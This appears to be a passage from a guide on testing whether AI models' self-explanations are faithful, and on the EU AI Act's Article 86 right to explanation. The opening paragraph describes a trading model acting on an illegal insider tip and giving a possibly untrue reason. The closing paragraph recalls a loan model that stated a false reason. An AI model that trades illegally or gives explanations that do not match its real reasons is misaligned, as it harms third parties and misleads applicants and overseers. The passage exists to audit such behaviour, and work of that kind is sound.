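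Suppose a trading model's explanation for acting on the illegal tip is that the company was close to bankruptcy. Before running any tests, the auditor should write down the prediction that follows from this explanation, which is that removing the threat of bankruptcy will lower the rate of illegal trades under every company name. A crossed design with two levels of financial pressure and four company names can test this. If the rate falls by a similar amount under all four names, the explanation has passed a serious test. If it falls only at Phoenix Asset Management, the explanation is incomplete at best. If it barely falls under any name, financial pressure was probably not an important cause.

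The auditor can also use the four names as a baseline. A 10-point fall after removing the threat of bankruptcy would mean little if changing the company's name moves the model's rate by 45 points. Since the model may give a different reason next time, the auditor should collect explanations from several runs and test each common one.

The same approach works for a model's statements of confidence, which its owner can check against its record. If an agent reports 80% confidence on many tasks and succeeds on about 80% of them, its owner has grounds to rely on that figure for similar tasks, whether or not the agent has any insight into its own workings.

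### The right to an explanation in the EU

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision made with AI. The current text, as it appears in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, sets three conditions:

- An organisation took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system of a kind listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The annex covers uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes one of its categories, critical infrastructure.
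- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation that used the system, not the company that developed the model, must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Other laws can create exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

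Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed many other duties but not those in Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable, under which the requirements for Annex III systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, start on December 2, 2027.

Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The text of the timetable doesn't settle whether people can use Article 86 before those rules apply. A company could argue that no system formally counts as high-risk until December 2027. A person seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 already applies and that Annex III already lists the relevant uses.

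Data protection law may already help that person. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European federation of consumer groups BEUC, describes the case of a woman who failed an automated credit check for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. BEUC argues that courts should read Article 86 the same way, and that an explanation must give people enough information to recognise a violation of their rights and complain about it.

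On that reading, a plausible explanation is not enough. In the earlier loan example, a bank that passed on the false statement about low income could lead the applicant to spend a year raising an income that had not affected the decision. If the bank had kept the full prompt, it could test the statement before sending it.
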